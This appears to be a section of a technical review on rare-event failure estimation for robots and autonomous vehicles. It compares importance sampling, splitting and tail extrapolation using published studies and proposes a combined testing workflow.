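*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian et al., 2026) used importance sampling to measure whether further training had made a four-legged robot more reliable. A learned risk model chose difficult terrain more often, and weighting the episodes corrected for this oversampling. With about 120,000 simulated episodes per policy, the estimated failure rate was 3.6 per 10,000 before the further training and 1.5 afterwards. At least 681 of the original policy's episodes were failures, compared with about 43 expected from 120,000 episodes without importance sampling.

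They also ran 50 weighted trials of a real robot arm putting a banana on a plate. The effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, was only 12.4. The estimated failure rate after training was 3.7%, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 6.6%.

He et al. use the same risk model to select training data, to decide when a specialist policy takes over, and to choose test episodes. They present this as a convenience, but failures that the model wrongly rates as low-risk will be underrepresented in both training and testing. Their intervals do not account for uncertainty in the risk model.

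Work on commercial trucks has focused on finding failures. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a trucking company's driving software in simulation while another vehicle cut in ahead. They added noise to the truck's perceived position of that vehicle. The software had no collisions in 2,000 ordinary runs. Adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary to find likely noise that causes a crash, produced collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. A second method, which trains a diffusion model to generate dangerous noise, produced nine collisions in 300 runs.

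The two percentages measure how well each method finds collisions, not how often the truck collides. The only direct evidence about that rate is the 2,000 runs without a collision, which give an upper bound of 0.15%. The adversary's collisions were also all similar to one another, while the diffusion model's were more varied and more likely. The truck could have avoided five of the diffusion model's nine collisions by braking, but the other four were unavoidable by the time braking was needed. Even a correctly weighted rate would depend on the assumed noise, which Warner and colleagues set as an upper limit for an acceptable sensor rather than measuring it on a truck.

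A long list of failures can contain few distinct ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 test scenarios in which 48 differed from the other four only in objects irrelevant to the car's driving. It also criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that those rates reflect real-world outcomes.

Other work tries to make learned proposals less likely to miss a failure region. In a test problem with three failure regions, *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) found that a light-tailed proposal missed the third region and gave a biased estimate, while a heavier-tailed one reached all three. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines several proposals to cover separate regions and reports accurate estimates for probabilities as low as one in 100,000.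 Both papers use mathematical and engineering test problems, often with far fewer random inputs than a long episode. Driving-system testers interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already use techniques similar to subset simulation, but called the large number of scenario variables a major limitation.

Researchers are adapting the same ideas to language-model agents, whose random word choices take the place of sensor noise. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) also note that an input that triggers a failure doesn't show how often the failure occurs.

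### Comparison with extrapolation

| | Importance sampling and splitting | Tail extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Control over the simulator's conditions and their probabilities, or the ability to save and restart its state | Severity scores from ordinary episodes |
| Main assumption | The proposal or levels cover every important kind of failure | The tail continues smoothly beyond the observed scores |
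| Unknown kinds of failure | A search can find them if the simulator can produce them | Cannot find them |
| Cost | Building the proposal or levels, then often thousands of runs | One set of ordinary episodes, with a bound that widens further out |
| If the simulator is wrong | The estimate inherits its errors | The fit can use real episodes instead |

An error in how often a condition occurs is fairly easy to repair, because the evaluator can recalculate the weights without running anything again.

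Inaccurate physics is a more serious problem, because these methods spend most of their runs in extreme situations, where simulators have been checked least. In the traffic simulator that Liu and colleagues used, near misses were realistic but crashes were far too frequent at some junctions. Splitting would only have reproduced those crash rates more efficiently. Extrapolation is the better choice when real near misses are plentiful and simulated crashes are doubtful, while direct simulation is better when the simulator is reliable and a failure can occur without near misses.

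### Provoking failures outside simulation

Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation partly because deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation. This objection applies mainly to physical robots rather than simulated ones. Because seeking failures can cause more collisions and dropped objects, He and colleagues limited the disturbances and kept people away from their robot.

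How much harm importance sampling adds depends on whether it is compared with the same number of ordinary episodes or with enough of them to give the same precision. In the warehouse example, 2,000 weighted episodes would cause about 100 severe collisions, whereas 2,000 ordinary ones would probably cause none. Matching the weighted test's precision would take a million ordinary episodes, which would also cause about 100 severe collisions. The weighted test therefore saves time without reducing the damage. A tail fit can avoid most of that damage by using near misses, but its estimate is less certain.

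Physical tests can therefore stop at moderate severity. The evaluator can use the real arm to measure how often the force passes 61 N, then simulate the stages from 61 to 143 N. This works only if the simulator can start from the states the real arm reached, and the simulator's accuracy above 61 N remains an assumption.

### Combining the methods

For a policy with a usable simulator, a sensible order of work is to search first, estimate second and extrapolate as a check:

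1. Search for failures with more than one method, and group them by cause so that 50 versions of the same skid count as one kind.
2. Estimate each kind's rate separately. Splitting suits failures that build up gradually, such as an ever firmer grip. Importance sampling suits known triggers, such as a frozen sensor or a wet floor.
3. Add the rates and their upper bounds, allowing for the number of bounds and assigning each failure to only one kind.
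4. Run a separate set of ordinary episodes, fit the tail and compare its predictions with the simulated rates.

The comparison should begin where ordinary counting is reliable. The arm passes 40 N in 5% of ordinary episodes, so a weighted estimate of 2% would suggest a faulty proposal or incorrect weights. The tail fit puts the rate of forces above 143 N at one in 10,000. If splitting gives one in 9,000, the two methods support each other, although they could still share an error if both used the same simulator. If splitting gives one in 2,000, the tail may become heavier beyond the range of the data, or the simulator may exaggerate large forces. The saved states just below 143 N would be a good place to look for the cause.

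This comparison has to exclude sudden failures, such as frozen sensors, because the fitted tail describes only ordinary grips. The ordinary episodes also provide a limited check on whether the search missed any kinds of failure. If 3,000 of them contain no failure outside the known kinds, the missed kinds have a combined rate of at most about one in 1,000 episodes, with 95% confidence.
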